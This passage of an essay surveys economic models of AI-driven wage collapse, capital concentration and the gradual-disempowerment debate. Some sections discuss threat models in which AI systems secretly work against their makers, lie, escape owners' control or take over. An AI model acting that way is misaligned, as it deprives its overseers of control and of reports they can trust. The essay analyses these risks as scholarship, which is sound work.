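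The balancing force is much weaker when capital is cheap. If the software in the bookkeeper example costs $1 an hour instead of $20, a wage cut from $30 to $25 reduces the saving from $29 to $24, which will deter almost no one. Lower wages still reduce the incentive to automate, but they would have to fall nearly to $1 before automation stopped saving money. In a summary for general readers, Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves warn that new tasks needn't arrive as fast as automation proceeds, and that nothing guarantees the balancing force is strong enough. Lower wages also deter only developers who seek profit, and not, for example, a laboratory that builds AI to beat a rival country.

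The model also assumes that people do the new tasks better than machines. But many new jobs combine old skills. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, judging the answer and trying again, all of which people did long before chatbots. An AI system that has mastered every component skill could do a new job as soon as somebody invents it. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, concludes that no economic law makes technology create jobs. Korinek argues that technology created jobs while people were the bottleneck in production.

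### Rising wages, then a collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what would happen as automation approached that point. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need for each. Over time, machines become able to do harder tasks. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another, much as a restaurant can't make up for having no waiters by hiring more cooks.

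At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and since the economy can't do without the rest, people's work becomes more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, the same number of people crowd into fewer and fewer of them. People stop being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

$$\hat{\Phi} = \frac{K/L}{1 + K/L}$$

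where $K$ is the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, in units that do equal amounts of work. If there is as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital, it happens at ten elevenths, or about 91%. Beyond that point some people work alongside machines at tasks that machines can also do, and everyone earns what an equally productive machine earns.

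So wages can collapse while some tasks still require people. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another, the wage climbs to almost seven times its starting level by the time machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. The wage then falls by about 85% before machines can do 91%, so years of strong wage growth would not rule out a collapse soon afterwards.

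That example holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and more machines make people scarce again, which raises wages. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If there is an endless supply of ever-harder tasks, their formulas and parameters imply that wages grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and grow fastest at about 9%. The parameters are illustrative, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they show that more automation can help workers up to a point and harm them beyond it.

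They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise by roughly 2% a year, along with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

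With the parameters that Korinek and Suh use, the collapse leaves wages almost two thirds below where they started, and they stay there while output grows by 18% a year. The bout of automation comes closest to what optimists expect, because balance returns without any new policy, but workers wait years for it.

The model leaves out much that matters to actual workers. In the model, everyone who wants a job finds one, and a single representative household owns both the labour and the capital, so it gets rich even as its wages collapse. When Korinek and Suh let workers' skills differ, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever-higher wages while most people's work loses much of its value. They also find that slowing automation can bring workers significant gains, but the economy then forgoes a growing share of its potential output.

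A more recent model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Workers move from cognitive occupations into all the others. Wages in cognitive work end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster than they would have. This is how the labour market would correct itself, with losses far smaller than in a collapse. But the model stops in 2030, and wages in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios also grow at first or hold up for a few years, so a mild start is consistent with both self-correction and a later collapse.

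### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) examines what happens if the race ends because AI systems can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He sorts work by whether the economy could keep growing without more of it. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, advancing science or keeping the peace, has to expand or it becomes extremely expensive. Supplementary work is pleasant to have, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests this may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

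In the long run, AI systems do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even if they and people at first specialise according to Ricardo's principle. Suppose people do all the cooking, AI systems write all the reports, and the economy needs both. As computing power grows, AI systems write more reports, but the number of meals stays the same. Eventually, another meal is worth so much more than another report that it makes sense to have AI systems cook as well.

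From then on, the cook is worth the computing power that she saves. Restrepo writes the wage of a worker with skill $s$ as

$$W(s) = A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$ is the amount of computing power needed to replace the worker at the hardest task they can do, and $A$ is what a unit of computing power produces. The wage isn't zero, because computing power always has some other use. But it stops rising with the economy. People whose supplementary work firms leave to them earn even less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise the firms would automate it. As computing power grows, the labour share falls towards zero.

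That limit may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs something like 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10<sup>21</sup>. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least tens of thousands of times the capacity of the computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>, which would make the contribution of all human brains negligible. Counting operations is a crude way to compare people with machines, and it doesn't show when computers would overtake brains.

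Restrepo also uses a thought experiment to prove that AI would not lower total wages. It extends the cook's option of cooking for herself to a whole economy. Imagine that 1% of workers move to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before AI existed. The rest of the economy loses what they added to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they had earned outside it, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. So total wages outside the zone must be at least as high as they were before AI.

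The proof is less reassuring than it seems. It concerns the total, so many individuals can still lose. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no AI or computing power at all, whereas workers today already benefit from machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse is exactly what it would be if machines could do nothing, which is far below what people earned before the collapse. Finally, the zone needs land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete for them with the rest of the economy, although he expects AI to help expand their supply.

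The effect on workers would depend on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate one task after another as it becomes affordable, and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is know-how, firms adopt each new method as soon as somebody discovers it, and affected workers can lose much of their pay at once. Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply in that case, because people whose work nobody can automate yet would earn large temporary premiums.

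Even if markets keep wages high enough to live on, people could lose the influence that Kulveit and his colleagues think comes with being needed. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed." An employer who pays people only because they save some computing power has little to fear from a strike.

### Land, energy and subsistence

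Wages could fall further if production depends on things that nobody can make more of. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues this for Epoch AI with a standard equation for an economy's output:

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

Here $L$ is labour, including the AI systems that can replace people, $K$ is capital, $W$ is land and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labour, capital and land all double, the wage stays the same. But land is fixed, so as labour and capital grow, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output.

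The size of the effect depends on what grows. Take $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, which are my own round numbers for illustration

Suppose that AI increases the labour supply a thousandfold. If capital doesn't grow at all, the wage falls by about 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, and a doubling of productivity would make up for it. Barnett thinks wages could crash early if AI systems multiply much faster than factories, railways and roads, but he also thinks it plausible that faster innovation will keep wages up for many years.

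He is more pessimistic about the long run because innovation can't continue forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy will push wages down. In Malthus's world, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because workers starved and the survivors' wages recovered. If AI systems can replace people, the supply of labour keeps growing even when wages are below human subsistence. Wages can then fall to the cost of running an AI system, which may well be less than the cost of feeding a person.

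Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses based partly on the equation, not results calculated from it. The argument about atoms shows that growth must end within the next 30,000 years, but his estimate for this century requires people and machines to run into scarcity much sooner. He also stresses that his estimates concern wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

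Korinek and Suh find that a resource in fixed supply worsens the outlook for wages even if machines never master every task. In their business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. When they add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25. The resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation.

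Barnett and Smith disagree less than their titles suggest. Barnett points out that people could keep a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food, and Smith agrees that this could happen if AI's owners bid up the price of energy. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Smith and Barnett differ on whether chips or energy will run short first. A shortage of chips would limit AI without depriving people of something they need, but if energy or land ran short, people would have to compete with data centres for it.

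### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that people might lose their role in production as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. Earlier machines had increased demand for horses in America. Railways needed horse-drawn wagons to carry goods to and from stations, and the number of horses and mules grew for decades, to more than 20 million in the 1910s. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the hauling too, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise and then fall in a similar way, because machines raise the value of the work they can't do until they can do that work too.

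Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but Smith explains that this didn't save them because more profitable uses competed for the same scarce resources. The expensive ones were land for stables in cities and the time of the people who looked after the horses. Feed wasn't the main problem, since calories became cheaper.

A horse's owner had little reason to keep it once it cost more than it earned. People, by contrast, belong to themselves, and many own homes, savings or shares. They also vote and buy what the economy produces. Buying is the weakest of these protections, because people who live on wages can buy less when wages fall. Ownership and votes can keep people fed when wages can't, but they don't make anyone's work more valuable. Leontief's comparison could therefore hold for jobs but not for living standards.

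Smith expects most governments to step in before AI's demand for energy starves anyone. He admits that markets have deprived people of necessities before. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving households short, and growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. The victims lived under British rule and couldn't vote it out, so the example fits his view that voters make the difference. It is less reassuring about places where people have no effective vote.

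The number of horses also partly recovered. Industry surveys in recent decades have counted several million in the United States, mostly kept for riding, showing and racing. Their owners have cars for transport and keep horses because they like them.

### Work that people want from people

Customers may likewise pay for work because a human does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, gives the "relational sector", services that people want from other people, as one of the first candidates for lasting scarcity. Korinek and Suh write of "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society reserves for people even though machines could do them. They find that with enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible.

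Restrepo doubts that a preference for the human touch would keep human work valuable. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human one. He also doesn't think parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked empathy. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It's much less so for a wedding, a confession or a concert by a favourite singer, where the person is a large part of what people want.

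Restrepo's ceiling on wages exists because enough computing power can replace any worker. If customers won't accept a replacement at any price, there is no ceiling, and pay can rise with the customers' incomes. Smith imagines a society with a GDP of $10 million per person, in which the rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Such demand could raise total wages even if it made up a small share of the economy. In the earlier example of an economy that grows from 100 units of output to 1,000, total wages would rise from 60 to 100 if people spent 10% of the 1,000 on human work. But this requires income to be widely spread. If a few owners of data centres receive most of it, they can each use only so many hairdressers, and everyone else may be too poor to hire anyone.

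It's also unclear how many workers this demand could support. Only a small fraction of chess players, for example, make a living from playing. A displaced accountant may have no talent for performing or comforting people, and if millions try, they will compete for the same customers. Customers must also be able to tell who did the work. This is easy at a barbershop but hard online, where a person can take credit for a letter or song that an AI system produced. Reserving jobs for humans by law would avoid the problem, but voters would have to accept worse or more expensive services wherever machines do the job better.

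### The assumptions that decide the matter

People who argue about AI and jobs often don't contradict one another. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the arguments guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. When they paired optimistic conclusions about employment with pessimistic ones, only 37% of the pairs were incompatible. Sam Altman and Ray Dalio, for instance, agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the displacement will correct itself without new policy. The guests aren't a sample of economists, but economists' models divide in much the same way, according to what they assume will be scarce.

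The most important assumption is that some essential work will remain that machines can't do or that customers or laws reserve for people. If there is enough of it, and investment keeps up with automation, wages can rise with the economy for a very long time. The growth of new occupations is only weak evidence that such work will last, because AI systems may learn the new occupations too. Jobs that people still do years after machines can do them well would be better evidence.

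If no such work remains, wages depend on the price of computing power in its best use. The hourly rent for an advanced chip is a better guide to that price than the falling cost of a given level of AI performance, because the same chips may be earning more in other uses. If the rent stays high while the number of chips multiplies, that supports Smith's argument. If it falls towards the cost of building and powering the chip, the cook's wage is heading for 20 cents.

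At that wage, whether the cook can afford to eat depends on the price of land and energy. Technology may keep both cheap for decades, or data centres may bid up their prices much sooner. Rising electricity bills near data centres would be an early but local sign of this. It would threaten subsistence if food, housing and energy prices kept rising faster than wages across whole countries.

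## If wages collapsed, would ownership and votes keep people in charge?

A cook whose work is worth 20 cents an hour can still live well if she owns part of the data centre that replaced her, or if the government taxes it and sends her some of the money. People in Moravec's oil states live roughly this way, and so do comfortable retirees. It's less clear that she would keep any influence, because shareholders often have little say in the companies they own and the government could stop her payments.

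### Living on capital

Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, replies to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they could still get income from capital or taxes. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, firms can quickly add more AI systems by building more computers, and competition may push their pay down to what it costs to run them. If their pay stays higher, governments can tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, since AI systems could invest for them.

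This isn't reassuring for most people. Only a small fraction of humanity owns much capital, so Davidson expects economic power to become highly concentrated. He doubts only that everyone would lose it. He imagines a few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were obedient and honest, these people would learn that they were about to lose power and could agree to prevent it. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is obedient is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

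Kulveit replied below the post that property and taxes depend on the state, so people without wages would rely more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on it. A commenter answering in Kulveit's place said that people who lose their savings today can live on their wages, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer, because a single bad government decision does far more harm to people who have nothing else to live on.

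Kulveit also doubts that formal power amounts to control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from the customs collectors of about the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say over customs and could spend the money. It still bears the king's title, but the king no longer decides what happens to the revenue. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution in the same way, while politicians approve whatever the systems produce. If the systems instead served a president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects the state and its citizens to fight that.

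Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power knowing they could meet a similar fate. The comparison therefore fits a violent takeover better than a gradual drift. It also doesn't explain why leaders with truthful AI advisers would let themselves lose power. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that they might do it knowingly, accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. Rivals who refused such bargains might not stay powerful long enough to matter. Accepting one is plausible for leaders who don't care what happens after they die, but less so if AI medicine lets them expect to live for centuries.

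Money might not give people control over culture either. Davidson thinks that human customers would decide which films and ideas succeed, even if AI systems made them all. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want. He said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But a company that owns them may care only whether the audience keeps watching.

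### Three conditions that would block the scenario

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised similar doubts when Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk discuss it. He listed three properties of today's world that he expects to last:

- AI systems are obedient enough that their makers can easily prevent outrageous lies and tampering with measurements.
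- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- No country finds itself in a conflict where risking the destruction of humanity looks like a good idea.

Roger thought the property about obedience could fail. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing people would secretly work against its makers, and perhaps another 10% that it would lie in serious ways without any such plan. But if all three properties hold, owners can still redirect their machines, and politicians can still change a system that is obviously hurting people. He asked how shareholders would then lose their money.

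One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this but thought serious disempowerment could happen anyway. Manipulation often works through technically true statements, so preventing lies wouldn't prevent it. AI systems could hold power in practice without any legal rights, because competition would push companies to let them make decisions nobody can properly check. The mere prospect of war could create the same pressure. The author expected the limit on AI rights to break down first, and remarked that people already know very little about what the companies they own shares in are doing.

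Roger replied that these companies still mostly serve their shareholders, which is why people buy shares. He's right that they serve shareholders financially. The law and the managers' own pay push a company to produce dividends, even for shareholders who understand nothing about it. But dividends can keep arriving for years after shareholders have lost any influence over what the company does, so the example also supports his opponent.

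### Old owners and new wealth

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that humanity would probably lose its dominant position even if it owned all the capital at the start and everything stayed peaceful. His main evidence is the European aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, so nobody was better placed to pay for factories and railways. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or worse.

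Millidge thinks they failed partly because a new kind of capital appeared. A field's yield was predictable, so a landlord could charge a tenant farmer almost everything the land produced beyond what the farmer needed to live on. Factories earned far more from each acre, and only the industrialist knew how much. Suppose a site earns a farmer $10,000 a year beyond his costs and would earn a factory owner $100,000. A landlord who knows only about farming charges $10,000, and the factory owner keeps the other $90,000 and builds a second factory. Even landlords who suspected that factories earned more had to compete with one another for tenants.

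They could have sold their land and bought shares in everything, as index fund investors do today, but most of the growth was in new firms. Many of these began with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so outsiders had little to buy. Technology start-ups later grew in much the same way, and Millidge points out that no fund can buy a piece of every new one. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital that nobody can predict. Investors in an AI-run company would also have much less information than the systems running it, so they might still hold their shares long after losing control.

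One weakness of the comparison with aristocrats is that they didn't own the industrialists. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats held some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers were fully devoted to enriching them. The aristocrats would then have kept their share. If AI systems are that loyal, their owners have nothing to fear from cleverer newcomers. Davidson adds that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own capital, because an owner can let a system make money unsupervised and still keep the profit.

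Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act entirely for themselves. He expects them to arise from mistakes, hostile people or a slow loosening of control, and he wants regulation to prevent this. His forecast for humanity as a whole therefore depends on AI systems escaping their owners' control. His explanation of how new wealth bypasses old wealth doesn't require such an escape, and it may apply to a teacher with a pension fund even if every AI system remains under the control of the billionaire who owns it.

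### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

If a holding grows at a yearly rate $r$ in an economy that grows at a rate $g$, its share of the economy changes over $t$ years by the factor

$$\frac{s_t}{s_0} = \left(\frac{1+r}{1+g}\right)^t$$

Suppose a family's savings grow 5% a year while the economy grows 20% a year. After 20 years the savings are 2.65 times larger, but the economy is about 38 times larger. The family is richer, but its share of the economy is about 7% of what it was. If land prices have risen as fast as the economy, the family's savings buy only about 7% as much land as before.

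The savings might grow this slowly because the family missed the new industries, as the aristocrats did. But a family that invested perfectly could get the same result by spending most of its returns. If its savings earn 20% a year and it spends three quarters of that income, the savings grow by 5%. People who live on their capital have to spend some of what it earns, and those who own little have to spend most of it.

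Millidge says existing owners can't keep control of a growing economy unless they capture 100% of the new value, because even a 1% leak compounds. This is true in the very long run, but how quickly their share shrinks depends heavily on the size of the leak. If owners miss 1% of the growth in the example, their wealth grows 19.8% a year instead of 20%. After 20 years they still have about 97% of their original share, and that share takes more than 400 years to halve. If they miss half of the growth, their wealth grows 10% a year, and after 20 years their share has fallen to about 18% of its original size. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today.

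### Which people would own it

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel examine how inequality among people would change if capital earned all the income. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably hold in a fully automated future.

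In the past, the accumulation of capital partly corrected itself. A worker can use only so many tools, so as the rich saved more, each additional machine earned less and the workers who used the machines earned more. This feedback works only while machines need workers. If robots can operate the extra machines, the rich can keep accumulating them without greatly reducing what each one earns, and wages no longer rise in response.

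Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

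But people don't hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help build computers or robots. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a home's value comes from an ageing building and its closeness to other people. Company shares are much more likely to gain from automation, but their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned none.

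Differences in saving would widen the gap further. In a made-up example, capital earns 20% a year. A family with $100,000 earns $20,000 a year and spends all of it, so its savings never grow. A family with $10 million earns $2 million in the first year, and each year it spends a tenth of its income and reinvests the rest. After 20 years, the richer family has about $274 million. Its wealth has gone from 100 times the poorer family's to more than 2,700 times, although both earned the same rate of return.

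In practice the richer family would probably invest better. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% in Trammell and Patel's latest figure. They point out that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an ordinary American retirement saver could not. They say AI might make it easier to pool small savings and value private companies, but they doubt that it would close the gap entirely.

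New fortunes have regularly displaced old ones because the founders of successful companies keep much of what they create. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people own and leave to their heirs. Almost everything would then eventually belong to the heirs of the people who were richest when automation arrived. Millidge instead expects rapid turnover, with the old owners losing out to machines, because the AI systems in his scenario keep some of what they earn. Most people would end up with a tiny share under either forecast.

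The gap between rich and poor countries would widen too. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines for their underused workers to operate, but this stops helping once nobody needs the workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that unless the rich become more generous than they have ever been, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital or its income is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Such a tax would work only if governments were willing to collect it and share the proceeds.

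### Taxation and representation

Governments that tax work and trade need some cooperation from taxpayers, who can hide income, stop working, leave or rebel. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war. A rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil, needs much less cooperation. The American colonists demanded representation if they were to be taxed, but a ruler who doesn't need taxes may be able to refuse such a demand.

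In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI. The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals can leave a country worse governed and even poorer. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose much of their reason to invest in people. In an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine warned that this would make gradual catastrophes more likely.

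He also considered a milder outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes his best case, which resembles "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Everyone would live well, but people without much capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world.

### What oil did to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's dependence on oil exports predicted its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. After allowing for income, earlier democracy score and several other differences, he found that countries more dependent on oil scored lower. The estimated loss was about 1.5 points for a country as dependent as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. Ross also found evidence that oil governments tax their citizens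 less and spend more on the means to repress them.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using records for up to 168 countries, some of which go back to 1800. If oil damages democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises, or at least fall behind similar countries without oil. They found no such effect over the long run, and if anything, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

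Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined these data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and argued that Haber and Menaldo had combined two different periods. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many producing countries nationalised their industries and prices rose sharply. They found that from about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil were less likely to become democracies. This supports the worry about AI more than a simple average over two centuries does, because the harm appears when the money goes to the government. It also limits the worry, since helping a dictator stay in power is different from turning a democracy into a dictatorship.

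Norway shows that a democracy can survive an oil windfall. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for women from 1913, long before it found its first big oil field in 1969. By then it had honest officials, strong unions and voters who expected to share in the money. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and a budget guideline limits what it normally spends from the fund to about 3% of the fund's value a year. Countries that build such institutions before AI income arrives may keep them.

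But Norwegians still do most of Norway's work, pay tax on their wages and serve in its army. The same is broadly true of people in Ross's oil states, where governments need soldiers and police even if they don't need taxpayers. None of these studies includes a government that could replace its taxpayers, officials and soldiers all at once. AI could therefore have a much larger effect than oil, and we can't tell from these studies how much larger.

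### Income or bargaining power

The most direct way to share AI income is to tax the use of AI. AI companies measure and sell their systems' work in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and a token tax would take a small part of the price. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the news site Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution. If these companies earned $1 trillion a year in the United States, that would raise $30 billion, or roughly $90 per American. A much higher rate could support people who have lost their wages. But the government would then depend on the AI companies for revenue, as an oil state depends on oil, and would have good reason to protect their sales. The people receiving the payments could withhold only their votes.

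A public fund gives citizens something closer to ownership, but politicians may still control how much it pays. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, with oil prices low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs approval in each year's budget. Alaskans' votes still gave them some power over the size of the dividend. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018 while trailing in the polls, and the winner had promised larger payments.

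Shares that people own individually are harder to take away, because courts can enforce their claim. Ownership can still become concentrated if people are free to sell. In the early 1990s Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few investors ended up with control. Davidson suggests a scheme that would prevent this. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone money, require them to invest it in the market, and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income of their own, and the state wouldn't have to redistribute every year.

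Owning shares would protect people's income better than their influence. If people spent the whole return, their holdings would stay the same size, and in an economy growing by 20% a year, their share of the total would fall to less than 3% of what it was within 20 years. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest enough for their holdings to grow as fast as the economy. Even now, small shareholders have little control over managers unless they vote together, for example through a pension fund.

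To keep bargaining power, people need something that governments or companies can't easily do without. A vote counts only if the losers of an election leave office, which ultimately depends on soldiers, judges and officials refusing to help them stay. Laws that keep humans in some of those posts might protect people's influence better than a larger dividend would. But Davidson warns that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are better motivated and more capable. That argument is strongest where people can check the results and take back control, which is hardest to guarantee with an army.

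Drago and Laine prefer to keep people useful. They want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive and that ordinary people can own and run themselves, and they want stronger democratic institutions. If this worked, it would preserve the incentive that the other schemes try to replace. But the wage problem returns, because a person with an AI assistant stays useful only as long as the two together do better than the assistant alone.

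### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

Matthew Barnett, who expects wages eventually to fall below subsistence, agrees with Millidge that humanity will probably lose its dominant position even if AI arrives gradually and peacefully. But he doesn't think this is necessarily bad. In a comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he pointed out that aristocrats' individual interests didn't always match those of their class. Many gained from industry, some became industrialists, and over time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about keeping their class on top. Most people today are glad that the aristocracy declined. Barnett thinks people could come to share control with advanced AI systems, as parents do with their children, if those systems deserve moral consideration too.

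One reply called this "complete, advance capitulation" to whoever takes over and asked whether Barnett would hand over all his possessions. Anyone can make a defeat look good by adopting the winner's values. The commenter was more worried about whether the winners would care about people, especially if people didn't seem to care about themselves.

Barnett has answered elsewhere that people could rely on the law. Each person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people live safely because the law protects their lives and property. Retired people live on what they own without having to be useful, and humanity could do the same. An objector replied that chimpanzees could never have made a law that kept humans out of their forests, and that if AI systems earned higher returns than people, they would end up owning nearly everything.

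The comparison with individuals works because most people need the same laws. If a court lets someone seize one family's house, other families have reason to fear for theirs. AI-run companies may also need secure contracts and property, which would give them a reason to respect everyone's. But rulers can protect property within their own group and ignore it elsewhere. European settlers in America had elaborate property laws and still took most of the land from the people who already lived there.

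The history of the aristocracy is also inconclusive. One commenter said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another answered that people remember only the families that survived. By one estimate, Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles in the 18th century, about 2% of the population, and few of their descendants can be living on rent from land today. Some became comfortable professionals and others slid into obscurity. The outcome was peaceful in Britain, but revolutionaries in France and Russia killed or dispossessed many nobles.

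Barnett's moral argument also depends on whether AI systems have experiences and interests of their own. When aristocrats lost power, farmers and factory workers eventually gained from it, and they could enjoy what they gained. If AI systems do have experiences and interests, a world they largely control might be full of flourishing lives, but otherwise people's loss of power would benefit no one, even if it happened peacefully.

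## Can social institutions and cultural variety restrain AI?

Besides owning shares and voting, people resist changes they dislike by striking, suing, boycotting, writing safety codes and founding organisations. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, built their reply to Joy on activities like these. Brown and Duguid (2000) first answered him within weeks, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Their longer version of 2001 adds a good deal about self-replication and institutions.

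### Tunnel vision

Brown and Duguid think Joy saw the technology clearly but saw little of what surrounds it. They call this tunnel vision and find it as often in optimists as in pessimists, because both predict society's future by looking only at the technology. This is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and dictates social change.

Brown and Duguid give the example of forecasters in the 1990s who expected the internet to let people leave big organisations and set up on their own at home. According to the figures they cite, the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first five-year fall since 1960, just as the internet was spreading. Part of the forecast was early rather than wrong, since working from home did become common two decades later, but it took a pandemic that closed offices, rather than technology,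 to bring that about.

A related mistake is to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Brown and Duguid accuse Joy of jumping in this way from short protein chains that copy themselves to a species of robots. If each of ten steps is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance of completing all ten is only about 11%. But this weakens Joy's argument only if every step is necessary and uncertain. Kulveit and his co-authors would say that competition makes each step in their scenario likely.

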